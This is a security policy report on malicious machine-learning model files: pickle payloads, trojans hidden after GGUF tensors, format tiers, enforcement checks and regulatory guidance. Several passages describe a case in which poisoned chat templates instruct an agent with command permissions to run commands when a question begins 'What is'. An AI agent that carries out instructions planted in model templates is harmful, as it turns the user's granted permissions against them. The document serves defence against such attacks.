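Mir2k's models contained an 11 MB Windows trojan after the last tensor. GGUF readers load tensors from the positions listed in the file and ignore anything beyond them, so the models worked normally. In one model, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, which would hide it from a scanner that read only the end of the file. In the other, the trojan was compressed and had no recognisable signature. A tool can detect both by calculating where the last tensor should end and checking whether the file continues well past that point.

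Even after Mir2k changed the templates on 26 November, the trojan couldn't start by itself. ThreatRoundup explains that a victim had to copy the command from the model's reply and paste it into PowerShell, a Windows command program. The timdedid attack didn't require the user to copy and paste a command, but it worked only if the user had given an agent permission to run commands. The trigger, "What is", begins so many questions that it would have appeared almost at once.

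The figure of more than 2,400 "victims" in Düzgün's headline is a count of downloads. One person may download a model several times, and automated programs download models that nobody runs. Mir2k's downloads before 26 November also lacked the command that started the trojan. The number of infected people is therefore probably much lower than 2,428, and could be zero. The count omits copies obtained elsewhere, such as a timdedid model on Ollama's site.

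Attackers can inflate download counts too. The fake OpenAI release had about 244,000 downloads, but the news site Claw Times reported that HiddenLayer suspected many were artificial.

Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects these attacks, and so has some interest in drawing attention to them. But other researchers can check the files, so this interest doesn't make the five cases less real. The number of attacks the scan missed is more uncertain. The scan covered only models that were public on one day, and Düzgün does not report testing it on deliberately disguised templates.

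### Comparison with pickle attacks

Known pickle attacks are also fewer than headlines suggest. JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face in early 2024. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95% were PyTorch models, which were then usually saved in pickle format. But most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, and JFrog considered only ten "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by the security news site HITB (2024).

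The 2026 cases described so far include 31 fake Qwen2 repositories, the fake OpenAI release, the two models JFrog described and the five Düzgün found, for a total of 39 repositories but only five separate campaigns. These totals can't show which kind of attack is more common, because researchers used different methods in different years and one attacker can publish dozens of copies.

The attacks differ more clearly in what they require from the victim and in whether a safetensors-only rule would stop them.

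| Attack | What the victim must do | Would a safetensors-only rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle weights | Load the file without a restricted loader | Yes |
| Repository code (fake Qwen2, JFrog's models) | Turn on `trust_remote_code` | No, if the folder also has valid safetensors weights |
| Separate script (fake OpenAI release) | Run the script by hand | No |
| Flaws in Transformers and diffusers | Load a model with an outdated library | No |
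| Template that instructs an agent (timdedid) | Let the agent run commands | Yes, but only because these models were GGUF files |
| Trojan after the last GGUF tensor (Mir2k) | Paste a command from the model's reply | Yes |

The "yes" for timdedid depends on where the attacker put the template, because the rule would allow the same template in a text file beside safetensors weights. The Mir2k attack would be harder to adapt to safetensors, whose reader rejects extra data, but the attacker could store the trojan as a separate file in the folder.

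Pickle was once the easiest way to attack a user because the user only had to load the file. Since PyTorch 2.6, an ordinary pickle attack on a PyTorch user works only if someone has switched off a default protection, much like an attack through repository code. But many older installations and other libraries still load pickles without restrictions. Whoever directed ARTEX evidently thought pickles were still worth using, and included two.

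The format of the weights is probably the more urgent problem for a company that still loads pickle files from untrusted sources without a restricted loader. Once the company bans those files, nearly all the remaining attacks in the table come through files other than the weights. The ban is worthwhile, but it isn't enough to make a model safe to load.

A bad template could produce wrong labels in a program that sorts product reviews, but in a coding agent with access to company servers, the same template could do far more damage than a password stolen from one engineer's laptop.

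### Counts that would settle the question

A fair comparison would apply one method to the whole hub and count working attacks of every type in the same period. It would have to include repositories that Hugging Face has removed, since a scan of public models misses attacks that the site caught quickly. It should also separate harmless demonstrations from real attacks and count attack campaigns as well as individual copies.

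Only Hugging Face could properly estimate how many different users downloaded each malicious model while the attack was active, because it has the removed files and the download records. For Mir2k, it would count only users who downloaded a model after the template changed.

Researchers also need to know how often people turn on `trust_remote_code`. If one load in 1,000 uses it, malicious repository code will rarely run, but at one in five it would be a larger danger than most pickles. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines models from several hubs, including Hugging Face and ModelScope, that run custom code. Counting such models is useful, but users' settings matter more. A company can find its own settings by searching its programs for `trust_remote_code=True`.

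The count of malicious templates would be surprisingly cheap. Fogel and colleagues found 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 different templates among them. At ten minutes each, people could read them all in about 520 hours:

3,130 × 10 ÷ 60 = 522 hours

Reviewers could compare each template with the original author's version and publish the results. They could also mix in 100 disguised malicious templates to measure how many they miss, then run gguf-radar on the same collection. If both the reviewers and the tool caught nearly all of the planted templates and found only a few real attacks, Düzgün's low count would be much more credible.

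## Writing and enforcing the three tiers

A format policy should classify the combination of a file's format, the program that loads it (including its version and settings), the model's source, and the other files in the folder. A rule based only on format, such as "safetensors allowed, pickle prohibited," is not enough because the same file can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another.

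### What the policy should classify

The risk from a model file depends partly on the program that loads it, as a flaw in SGLang, a program for serving language models, shows. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described how an attacker could hide Python code in a GGUF file's chat template. SGLang's reranking service, which sorts documents by relevance, ran templates without restrictions, so a request to it would run the attacker's code on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. If another program loads the same file but runs templates in a restricted engine, the attack fails.

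Settings can also differ from what an engineer expects. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports that several of NeMo's functions for importing Hugging Face models always turned on `trust_remote_code`. An engineer who never changed the setting would still have run any Python files in the repository.

Accompanying files can make a safe format dangerous, as Unit 42 showed with a `config.json` that ran code beside valid safetensors weights. The whole folder should therefore get the tier of its most dangerous part. The main rule could read:

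> A production system may load a model only if the company's registry lists the hash of every file in the model, classifies the set as "allowed", and names the loader version and settings in use.

A model that needs repository code stays in the sandbox until someone has read the code. PyTorch recommends distributing a model's weights and Python code separately. A company can do the same internally by keeping the weights in its model registry and the reviewed code with its other source code. Most model scanners are little help with the review. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners on repositories with custom code and got no findings in the code that runs during loading, because the tools mainly examine model files.

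### A proposed classification

The table assumes that the model comes from an outside publisher the company knows. Asterisks mark the tiers that are most open to dispute.

| Format | Tier | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Allowed | Current official reader | The file can't choose code to run |
| GGUF | Allowed | Patched reader, at least llama.cpp b8146 or SGLang 0.5.11; approved template; nothing after the last tensor | Stores values, but templates run and readers have had memory errors |
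| NumPy arrays | Allowed | `allow_pickle=False` | Ordinary arrays hold numbers, but object arrays hold pickles |
| XGBoost JSON | Allowed | Training settings in a text file, not a pickle | The library fixes the model's structure |
| ONNX* | Allowed | ONNX 1.21.0 or later; no operator library from the model's publisher | Short list of operations |
| PyTorch checkpoint* | Sandboxed | PyTorch 2.10.0 or later in weights-only mode; convert to safetensors | Pickle, with a restricted loader that has had flaws |
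| joblib and other pickles* | Sandboxed | Convert to ONNX or safetensors | Can call any function |
| TorchScript | Sandboxed | Extract the weights, or serve in isolation | Contains code as well as tensors |
| Keras 3 (`.keras`)* | Sandboxed | Keras 3.15.0 or later, safe mode on | Can name Python classes and functions |
| Skops | Sandboxed | Skops 0.13.0 or later; a reviewer approves each type | Can name Python classes and functions |
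| NeMo | Sandboxed | Current NeMo; classify every file in the archive | Configuration names classes, and the archive often holds a pickle |
| SavedModel | Sandboxed | No network access | Operations can read, write and send files |
| Legacy HDF5, whole model* | Prohibited | Ask for a `.keras` or weights-only copy | Can hold saved Python code |

If the publisher is unknown, the company should prohibit the sandboxed formats too, and use the allowed ones only where a tampered model could do little harm. If the company built the model itself and signed it, a sandboxed format can go into production under an exception.

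A rule that isolates every load would sandbox all thirteen formats. A strict weights-only rule would instead prohibit ONNX and exempt most scikit-learn models. A rule based on origin would allow a joblib file with a trusted signature. The table allows this only for in-house files, because someone could steal an outside publisher's signing key.

Supporters of inspection would allow PyTorch checkpoints that load in weights-only mode. This is the closest decision in the table. Cherny corrupted memory in that mode with a file that declared a large tensor but contained very little data, and PyTorch's security team closed the report as out of scope. NVD records a similar flaw fixed in version 2.10.0, but Cherny doesn't name a fixed version. Since most of these checkpoints are easy to convert, the company loses little by converting them first and never loading the pickle in production.

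Some people would also allow `.keras` files that contain no Lambda layers, but several bypasses of Keras's safe mode worked without custom code in a Lambda layer. Legacy HDF5 is no more dangerous than pickle, but the table treats it more strictly because any publisher with a current copy of Keras can re-save the model in the newer format.

The version numbers will go out of date before anything else in the policy. They belong in a separate list that the security team can update without asking managers to approve the whole policy again.

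### Recognising a format from its contents

Anyone can rename a file, and some extensions don't reliably identify the format even without deception. According to PyTorch, `.pt` and `.pth` are only conventions. A scanner that relies on extensions can miss a pickle, as PickleScan did in tests by Digregorio and colleagues.

A general file-type detector can make a first guess at a file's format. *Magika* (2024) describes one that Gmail and Google Drive use on hundreds of billions of files a week. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and a neural network picks the most probable of 113 types. In a 14 GB model, those 1,536 bytes are about 0.00001% of the file. That may be enough to sort files, but a company shouldn't approve a model based on its probable type.

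A stricter checker looks for known byte patterns and then parses the file in full:

| Pattern | Likely format | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `GGUF` at the start | GGUF | Check that the file ends where the last tensor ends |
| Eight-byte length, then `{` | safetensors | Check that the tensors exactly fill the file |
| Hexadecimal 93, then `NUMPY` | NumPy array | Reject arrays of Python objects |
| Hexadecimal 89, then `HDF` | HDF5 | Look for a saved model structure |
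| `PK` at the start | ZIP archive | List the files inside |
| `ustar` at byte 257 | TAR archive | List the files inside |
| Hexadecimal 80 at the start | Pickle | List the opcodes without running them |
| None of these | Old pickle, JSON, ONNX, SavedModel or unknown | Try each parser |

The HDF5 pattern can appear at the start of the file or, after a block of unrelated data, at byte 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on. The oldest kinds of pickle have no opening pattern, so the checker has to try reading the file as opcodes up to a STOP. ONNX and SavedModel both use protobuf, which also has no opening pattern, so the checker has to parse them against each format's published definition.

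ZIP archives are the most common source of confusion, because at least five model formats use them. The names of the files inside usually identify the format. A PyTorch checkpoint contains `data.pkl`, and TorchScript adds `constants.pkl` and a folder of code. A `.keras` archive contains `config.json`, a Skops archive contains `schema.json`, and a NumPy archive contains only `.npy` files.

The checker must then examine each of those files in turn. For a `.nemo` model, it would go through these steps:

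1. It recognises the outer file as a TAR archive and lists the contents: `model_config.yaml` and a `.pt` file.
2. It searches the YAML file for names of classes or functions that NeMo would import.
3. It recognises the `.pt` file as a ZIP archive and finds `data.pkl` inside.
4. It lists the pickle's imports and gives the whole model the tier "sandboxed".

A checker that stopped at the first step would have missed the pickle two levels down. NeMo's related `.qnemo` archives are less dangerous because they hold a safetensors file instead of a pickle, but their YAML file still needs checking.

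Unpacking an archive is itself risky. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ARV 100* warns that an archived file's path can lead outside the target folder. A file named `../../loader.py`, for example, could overwrite one of the company's own programs. Before unpacking, the checker should read the list of file names and reject any such path. It should also limit the number of nested archives and the total unpacked size.

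The checker should also reject any file that fits two unrelated formats, such as the combined safetensors and ZIP files from the 2023 audit. Once the checker has identified the format, production code should call the loader for that format directly, because a loader that detects the format itself may get a different result.

### Formats that nobody has classified

Unknown formats should be prohibited by default. If the policy only lists banned formats, a new format can enter production before anyone has examined it.

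Scanner vendors' lists can't fill this gap. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats*, last updated in October 2025, doesn't include NeMo, Skops or XGBoost, but the company's page on its scanning rules describes a check for malicious NeMo configurations, so the list may be out of date. An engineer can test whether the scanner covers a format by scanning a harmless file that imitates an attack in that format.

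A team that wants to use an unlisted format should get a decision within, say, five working days. The reviewer needs to find out how far a file in that format can control which code runs, and which program would read it. If reviews take months, engineers will be tempted to put the file inside an approved archive or load it outside the official systems.

### Five places to enforce the rule

The company needs checks at several points because an engineer can avoid the download check by copying a model from a laptop, and a library update can change a loader after someone has approved the model. Commercial products can automate some of these checks. The rules below come from the vendors' documentation, which shows what kinds of rules the products support but gives no error rates.

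All downloads from model hubs pass through a **download proxy**, and the company's firewall blocks direct access to the hubs. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* and *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* give rules for such a proxy in Rego, a policy language. JFrog's *How to Prevent the Use of Unsecured ML Models* explains how to block downloads by name. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes a scanner that identifies the format from the file's contents.

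| Vendor | Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudsmith | Block a model unless Hugging Face's scan is complete and the verdict is "SAFE" | Hugging Face has labelled malicious files "Safe" when no scanner supported the format |
| Cloudsmith | Block a model if any file has one of 16 endings, including `.pkl`, `.bin` and `.gguf` | Misses `.pickle`, `.npz`, `.nemo` and `.skops` |
| Cloudsmith | Release a model at once if its publisher is on a trusted list | Skips every later rule |
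| JFrog | Block a model if its name matches a pattern such as `*.pkl` | Misses a pickle named `pytorch_model.bin` |
| Palo Alto Networks | Fail a model if its format isn't on an approved list, by default safetensors, safetensors index files, JSON and YAML | An approved JSON file can still name code to run, so this needs a separate check |
| Palo Alto Networks | Fail a model stored outside approved locations | The default accepts any Amazon or Google storage bucket and any local folder |

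The order of the rules affects the outcome. Cloudsmith runs the trusted-publisher rule first and stops if it matches, so a pickle file from NVIDIA or Microsoft is never checked against the format rule. A company that wants both rules should run the format rule first and use the publisher list only to add a label. The publisher rule also doesn't apply to models that staff upload directly, because those uploads lack Hugging Face's publisher information.

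Cloudsmith's file-extension rule blocks a whole repository because of one file. Most repositories that adopted safetensors kept their old pickle files, so this rule would block many models that also have a safetensors version. A company could instead copy only the approved files.

Production may load models only from the internal registry, which holds the approved copies. The registry records each copy's hashes, source, tier, required loader and review date. Palo Alto Networks' rule about locations can help here if a company replaces the default location with its own registry's address.

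The build pipeline can automatically search for `trust_remote_code=True`, `weights_only=False` and direct calls to pickle or joblib before the company's software reaches production. The search has to cover installed libraries as well as the company's own code, or it would miss a setting like the one in NeMo. The pipeline should also pin each loader to a specific version.

Just before a model starts, a deployment check recomputes the hashes, compares the installed loader with the current list of minimum versions, and confirms that no exception has expired. The company can also repeat the scan at this point. In Palo Alto Networks' sample scan result, a GGUF file fails because GGUF isn't on the approved list and because the file's chat template contains `__class__`, which attackers use to reach Python's more powerful functions. A company that approves GGUF would still want the template finding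 to block the model.

**Loader settings at run time.** Administrators should set the environment variable that forces PyTorch's weights-only mode. PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* also lists `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which makes a load unrestricted whenever the program doesn't specify a mode. The deployment check should block a model from starting if this variable is set. Both variables affect only `torch.load`, so a program that uses joblib or Python's own pickle module still loads files without restrictions.

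The company should run all these checks in a reporting mode for a few weeks before letting them block anything. JFrog's product can record a violation without stopping the download, and Palo Alto Networks' rules have an "allowing" mode. The reports will show which working systems the policy would have shut down.

### Exceptions

Some models will break the rules and still be worth running. Each exception needs a named owner, a reason, a compensating control (another measure that reduces the danger) and an expiry date. For a bank's credit-scoring model, the record might look like this:

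| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Credit scoring, joblib format, identified by its SHA-256 hash |
| Owner | Head of credit modelling |
| Reason | The ONNX version gave a different decision on 3% of last year's applications |
| Compensating control | In-house signed build, signature check before every load, no outbound network access |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, when the replacement is due |

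The exception covers one hash, so it doesn't extend to next month's version or to other joblib files. Someone other than the owner should approve it, because the owner needs the model to run. No exception should cover a failed hash or signature check, because nobody can tell which file the exception is for after a check fails.

Commercial tools may not allow such narrow exceptions. Palo Alto Networks' rule about unknown operators, for example, either blocks or allows all of them. To approve one model with a custom operator, an administrator would have to put that model in a separate group with its own settings, so that the looser rule doesn't apply to other models.

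The company also has to decide what happens on the expiry date. If the credit-scoring system shuts down immediately, owners will ask for dates many years away. It is better to block new deployments on that date, alert the owner's manager, and let the running copy continue for another 30 days. Renewal should require a new reason.

### A worked example with 1,000 models

Suppose a company has 1,000 models from known publishers, and they resemble the popular Hugging Face repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed in March 2025. It chooses a safetensors version where one exists. Three published shares give a rough estimate of the work:

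- 21% of the models exist only as pickles, or 27% by the same study's count of repositories.
- PyTorch's weights-only mode refuses 15.4% of those.
- 1.74% of models need repository code, since Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories.

With the 21% figure, the calculation is:

1,000 × 0.21 = 210 models that exist only as pickles

210 × 0.154 = 32 that weights-only mode refuses, leaving 178 to convert

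790 × 0.0174 = 14 others that need repository code, leaving 776 allowed

The last column of the table uses Qin and colleagues' 9.3% for recent models. It overstates the work because it counts every repository with a pickle as having only pickle files.

| Outcome | 21% only pickle | 27% only pickle | Recent models, 9.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed as they are | 776 | 714 | 891 |
| Converted to safetensors | 178 | 231 | 79 |
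| Sandboxed: refused by weights-only mode | 32 | 42 | 14 |
| Sandboxed: repository code to review | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Refused as malicious | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The last row draws on *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, whose full title is *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026). In that study, researchers loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face under observation, and their tool flagged 23 as suspicious:

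23 ÷ 77,974 × 1,000 = 0.3 per 1,000 models

The tool could have missed code that runs only after loading, and a suspicious model isn't necessarily malicious. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the company would refuse only about three models for this reason.

Conversion is most of the work. At two hours per model, including tests, the 178 conversions would take 356 hours, or about nine weeks for one person. Reviewing repository code would take much less time. Siddiq and colleagues found about 1.5 Python files per repository that could run during loading, so 14 models would have roughly 20 files to review.

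The choice of rule could matter more than the choice of share. Cloudsmith's file-extension rule would block about 449 of the 1,000 models, because 44.9% of the surveyed repositories contain a pickle file. More than 170 of those 449 models are also available in another format. The rule would also block GGUF models.

The 776 allowed models is the least certain number, because it is right only if every model with something other than a pickle has a version in an allowed format. Of the 1,000 models, 551 have no pickle, but some of those could be HDF5 files or SavedModels, and Kellas and colleagues also counted repositories with no model files. If 10% of the 551 were legacy HDF5, the company would refuse 55 models, more than it sandboxes in the first column.

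The other shares may not fit the company either. Kellas and colleagues judged formats by file endings, which they acknowledge are only a proxy, and they took the 15.4% from the most popular pickle-only repositories. A checkpoint that loads in weights-only mode may still fail conversion. The share of models with repository code covers all of Hugging Face, not just popular models. On ModelScope, a Chinese hub, that share was 4.65%, and at that rate 37 of the 790 models would need a code review instead of 14.

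The age of these studies is another problem. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on the site, about 60% of them from 2025 or 2026. A survey from March 2025 therefore missed most of what a company can now download. None of these studies covers models that companies train privately. A company could replace most of these estimates with actual counts by running the format checker over its own catalogue with blocking turned off.

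## How the format rule fits into software supply-chain policy

Companies that depend on outside software usually have a supply-chain policy for it. The policy covers the libraries that load models, because those are ordinary software packages. It often doesn't cover model files, because it was written for software that arrives as packages with names and version numbers.

| Part of the policy | How it works for a software package | How a model file can escape it |
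|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A tool lists the packages on each machine | A program can download a model when it starts, so no package list includes it |
| Source approval | Staff install packages only from approved registries | The same hub serves famous publishers and strangers, and an account name can change hands |
| Vulnerability management | A tool compares package versions with public lists of flaws | A malicious pickle has no entry in those lists, and the tool doesn't know which models a flawed loader reads |
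| Build integrity | A build system makes the program from reviewed source code | Someone else usually trained the model, and nobody can review billions of weights line by line |
| Incident response | Engineers return to the previous version | They also need to know which services loaded the bad model and what its code could reach |

General frameworks don't always close these gaps. P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply-chain risk, includes a control called *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data*, which covers how a company evaluates its models and tracks their origin. The control's definition concentrates on bias and poisoned data, so a company could deal with both and still load a pickle that runs commands.

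### The eight-nation guidance

Security agencies from eight countries have given more specific advice. The Australian Signals Directorate published the first version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), in October of that year. In March 2026 it released an expanded version with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (the National Security Agency).

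The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and its partners give only three sentences of advice on formats. They recommend "non-executable weight formats or immutable graph formats", along with safe loading settings such as weights-only mode. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand NCSC's PDF of the same guidance, instead recommends "non-executable and weight-only formats".

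The agencies don't name any formats. Safetensors clearly qualifies, and ONNX probably does as a graph format. TensorFlow's SavedModel is harder to classify, because it stores a fixed graph whose operations can access files and the network. A company that copies the agencies' phrase into its own policy would still have to decide whether to allow SavedModel. The advice is also looser than a ban on pickle, since a PyTorch checkpoint loaded in weights-only mode would satisfy it.

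The agencies say these methods "rarely have significant downsides compared to conventional serialisation methods". They give no figures. The surveys of popular Hugging Face repositories mostly support the claim, but it is too optimistic for a bank with hundreds of scikit-learn models, which are much harder to convert.

The March version goes further than the October one on record-keeping. It advises organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before use. It also tells them to require and maintain an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) as well as a software bill of materials. The October version described AIBOMs only as an emerging idea. Both versions suggest model scanners but warn that their effectiveness is hard to verify, and the March version adds that users should assess a scanner before relying on it.

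Some of the agencies' advice must be followed with care when the model is a pickle. They suggest pruning or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malware hidden in its weights, but an engineer normally has to load a model before pruning it, and by then any code in the pickle has run. The agencies also recommend keeping outside data on isolated systems until someone has tested it. A company should quarantine outside models in the same way, although the agencies don't recommend this.

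The agencies let each organisation prioritise measures based on its own risk assessment. That is reasonable for guidance aimed at everyone from firms that train models to firms that outsource everything, but it means a company could follow the guidance and still give file formats low priority.

### What OWASP's standard requires

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security standards, is easier to audit. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements that an assessor can test. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other likely targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems.

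Chapter 3 covers changes to models. The requirements below come from an April 2026 text of the chapter, OWASP's *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. Its numbering and wording may differ from the final version 1.0.

| Number | Level | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1 | 1 | A registry lists every deployed model artifact and produces an AIBOM |
| 3.1.2 | 1 | Authorised signers have signed every artifact, including configurations and tokenizers |
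| 3.1.3 | 1 | The system checks signatures and hashes at deployment and on loading, and rejects any failure |
| 3.2.5 | 2 | A permanent record shows who changed a model, when, and its state before and after |
| 3.2.7 | 2 | The company repeats its safety tests after quantizing a model |
| 3.1.4 | 3 | A map shows which services use each model in each environment |
| 3.1.5 | 3 | The model's record includes its approver, test results and approved environments |

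No requirement in this chapter mentions a file format. A signed pickle can satisfy 3.1.2 and 3.1.3, but loading it would still run any code its author put inside, so the company needs its format rule as well. Requirement 3.1.2 also means that the company must sign most public models itself after reviewing them, because few publishers do. OWASP covers supply-chain security for models separately, in chapter 6.

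OWASP's requirement 3.1.4, a map of which services load each format, applies only to level 3 systems. That level is questionable for a company that uses tiers, because if a safe format becomes dangerous, engineers need to know at once which services load it. A company aiming for level 2 would do well to build the map anyway.

### Duties and advice

The eight-nation guidance is advice, and so is most of what the US standards agency NIST publishes on the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) explains that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework emphasises understanding a system's components, dependencies and third-party relationships. NIST's profile for secure AI development, SP 800-218A, is also voluntary and extends the agency's general advice for software makers to AI models.

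The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to protect those systems against attacks that include tampering with pre-trained components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of products with digital elements to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the components they use directly. Neither law names pickle, safetensors or any other model format. Neither requires format tiers, though a company could use them to help show how it meets these duties.

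Voluntary standards can become binding through contracts and certification. OWASP suggests using AISVS in procurement, so a customer could write requirement 3.1.3 into a contract. Because the numbers can change between versions, the customer should check the number against the final text and cite it in the form OWASP recommends, `v1.0-C3.1.3`. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, has drafted requirements for AI systems, including one that companies inspect downloaded models before use and act on the results. That requirement would bind only companies that want the certificate or whose customers insist on it.

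### One model from request to approval

Suppose a company's support team wants to sort customer emails with a language model from a known publisher. The model is a GGUF file, and the team plans to run it in llama.cpp.

The team's request names the model, the exact revision, the purpose and the data the model will read. A security reviewer then checks the publisher. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* lists useful checks for this stage, including looking for verified status on the hub, comparing the account with the organisation's website, reading the account's history, and tracing the base model. The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 would probably have failed the comparison with OpenAI's website. None of these checks would reliably reveal that an attacker had taken over a genuine account the day before.

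If the publisher passes, the download proxy fetches the files, and the format checker examines the whole folder. The reviewer compares the chat template with the original author's and sets the tier to "allowed". The support team's manager decides separately whether the model is worth running. As with exceptions, the person who needs the model shouldn't set its tier.

The registry stores the approved copy and its tier. RAND, a research organisation, recommends restricting access to model weights by role. Its table of controls is mainly about theft, but the same restriction protects the tier, because any engineer who could edit that field could approve their own model.

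### The fields that make a search possible

The registry also produces the model's AIBOM. According to Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, an AIBOM typically lists where the training data came from, the model's identity, architecture and licence, the libraries used in training, and hashes of the files. These fields help a company trace a poisoned dataset or detect an altered file. They are less useful after someone discovers a flaw in a loader, because Ngo's list doesn't include the file format, and the training libraries may differ from the program that loads the model in production.

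A publisher can't supply that last detail, because it doesn't know which program each customer will use. The company has to add it to the publisher's AIBOM. For the email model, the finished record might contain:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, publisher and revision | Did we use the release that the publisher has withdrawn? |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of every file | Is this exact file on any of our machines? |
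| Format, from the file's contents | GGUF | Which models does a flaw in GGUF readers affect? |
| Formats inside or beside it | Jinja2 chat template | Which models does a flaw in template engines affect? |
| Loader, version and settings | llama.cpp b8146, templates restricted | Which copies run on a flawed version? |
| Derived from | Hash of the original safetensors weights | Can we rebuild the model in another format? |
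| Used by | Email sorter, production | Whom do we call, and what could an attacker reach? |
| Tier | Allowed, with reviewer and date | Who decided, and on what evidence? |

These entries must be machine-readable, because searching hundreds of PDF files would take too long in an emergency. OWASP gives SPDX and CycloneDX as examples of suitable formats, and its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to use CycloneDX for AI. CycloneDX lets a company add its own named properties to a component, so the tier and the loader can go in the same record as the publisher's fields.

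### When a loader has a new flaw

Suppose llama.cpp's developers announce that a malformed GGUF file can run code, and that build X fixes the flaw. The company's registry holds 60 GGUF models. An engineer searches for records with:

format = GGUF; loader = llama.cpp; version older than X; environment = production

The search returns 25 models, which 9 services use. Without the loader field, engineers would have to check all 60 by hand. At 20 minutes each:

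60 × 20 ÷ 60 = 20 hours

The company doesn't need to demote every GGUF file, because its policy classifies a format together with the program that loads it. It could respond in this order:

1. The security officer on duty moves "GGUF in llama.cpp before build X" from allowed to sandboxed. The deployment check then stops any new copy from starting on an old build.
2. Any service that accepts model files from customers stops accepting them.
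3. The registry alerts the owners of the 9 services.
4. The format checker searches the stored copies for the malformed field. If it finds one, the company prohibits that file and treats the case as a possible break-in.
5. Engineers install build X, compare the models' answers with earlier ones, and restart the services.
6. The security team makes X the minimum version, and GGUF in llama.cpp returns to the allowed tier.

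The second step is urgent because an attacker can exploit this kind of flaw only by getting a malicious file to the loader, and a service that takes uploads lets them do that directly, as happened in the Bleeding Llama attack on Ollama servers. The 25 models already in production pose less risk because their hashes match the copies the company reviewed, so nobody has altered them since. One could still have contained the attack from the start, when no reviewer knew what to look for, and the fourth step is meant to find it. If that search finds nothing, the services can keep running under a short exception, perhaps seven days, while engineers install the update.

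One person should be able to lower a format's tier at any hour, since a mistake would only delay a few deployments. Raising it again should require a second person's approval, because a mistake there puts a dangerous file next to customer data.

If no fix exists, the company can rebuild the model from its original safetensors weights and run it in a different program. The record should therefore include the source of the GGUF file. If rebuilding isn't practical, the company moves the service to a sandbox with as little customer data as possible, or shuts it down.

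Rolling back a model can undo a repair to its loader. Under Requirement 3.3.2 in OWASP's chapter 3, a rollback must restore a model's weights, configuration and dependencies together. If the saved state includes the loader, a rollback would bring back the flawed build. The deployment check therefore has to run after a rollback too.

A company that waits for a public advisory may also respond late, as the 81-day delay over the Transformers flaw showed. Someone should read the release notes of every approved loader, which is a small job because there are usually far fewer loaders than models.

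### Updates and retirement

When the publisher releases a new version of the email model, the company should treat it as a new model with no tier. The weights may be better, but the publisher could also have changed the template or added a Python file. The Mir2k models on Hugging Face became more dangerous through this kind of update. A draft HITRUST requirement calls for companies to document, test and approve every model change under their normal software change policy, and to read the release notes for outside models. The company should run the format checker again as part of that testing.

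When the team replaces the model, engineers stop the service, delete the working copies, and withdraw the approval for the old hash so that the file can't run again. They should keep the AIBOM record, because if researchers discover a year later that the publisher's release contained hidden code, the company can search for the hash and learn whether the file ever ran, on which machines, and with access to what data.

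### Suppliers and hosted services

Many companies use models whose files they did not choose. A hospital may buy imaging software that contains a model, or a retailer may send text to a language model that another company runs. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that accountability gaps may emerge as AI supply chains become more opaque. If a supplier loads a malicious pickle file, the customer's data may be exposed, however strict the customer's own policy is.

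With installed software, the hospital can often run its format checker over the installation folder before the product goes live. If the checker finds a pickle, the hospital can ask which loader reads it, whether updates replace it, and whether the supplier signs it. A pickle that the supplier made and delivered inside its signed software adds little risk, much like a company's own signed pickles. Letting the product download a pickle from a public hub at start-up is much harder to justify.

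With a hosted service there is no file to check, so the tiers don't apply directly. The registry should still have an entry for the service. At level 1, OWASP requires the entry to give the provider, the network address, the model's identifier and version if the provider reveals them, and any other model that requests may go to instead (3.5.1). Providers can change a hosted model without notice, so level 2 also requires a new security evaluation before high-risk work continues after a change (3.5.2), and logs of the exact identifier that the provider returned (3.5.3). At level 3, the system must stop or get explicit approval to continue if the provider doesn't reveal enough to identify the model (3.5.4).

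These requirements help a customer notice that a model has changed. They don't reveal what format the provider loads or how quickly it installs fixes, so the customer has to ask for that in the contract. The eight agencies recommend including security requirements in contracts early, along with audit rights and a clear division of responsibilities. They also want suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. None of their suggested terms mentions model formats, but a customer could add a clause such as:

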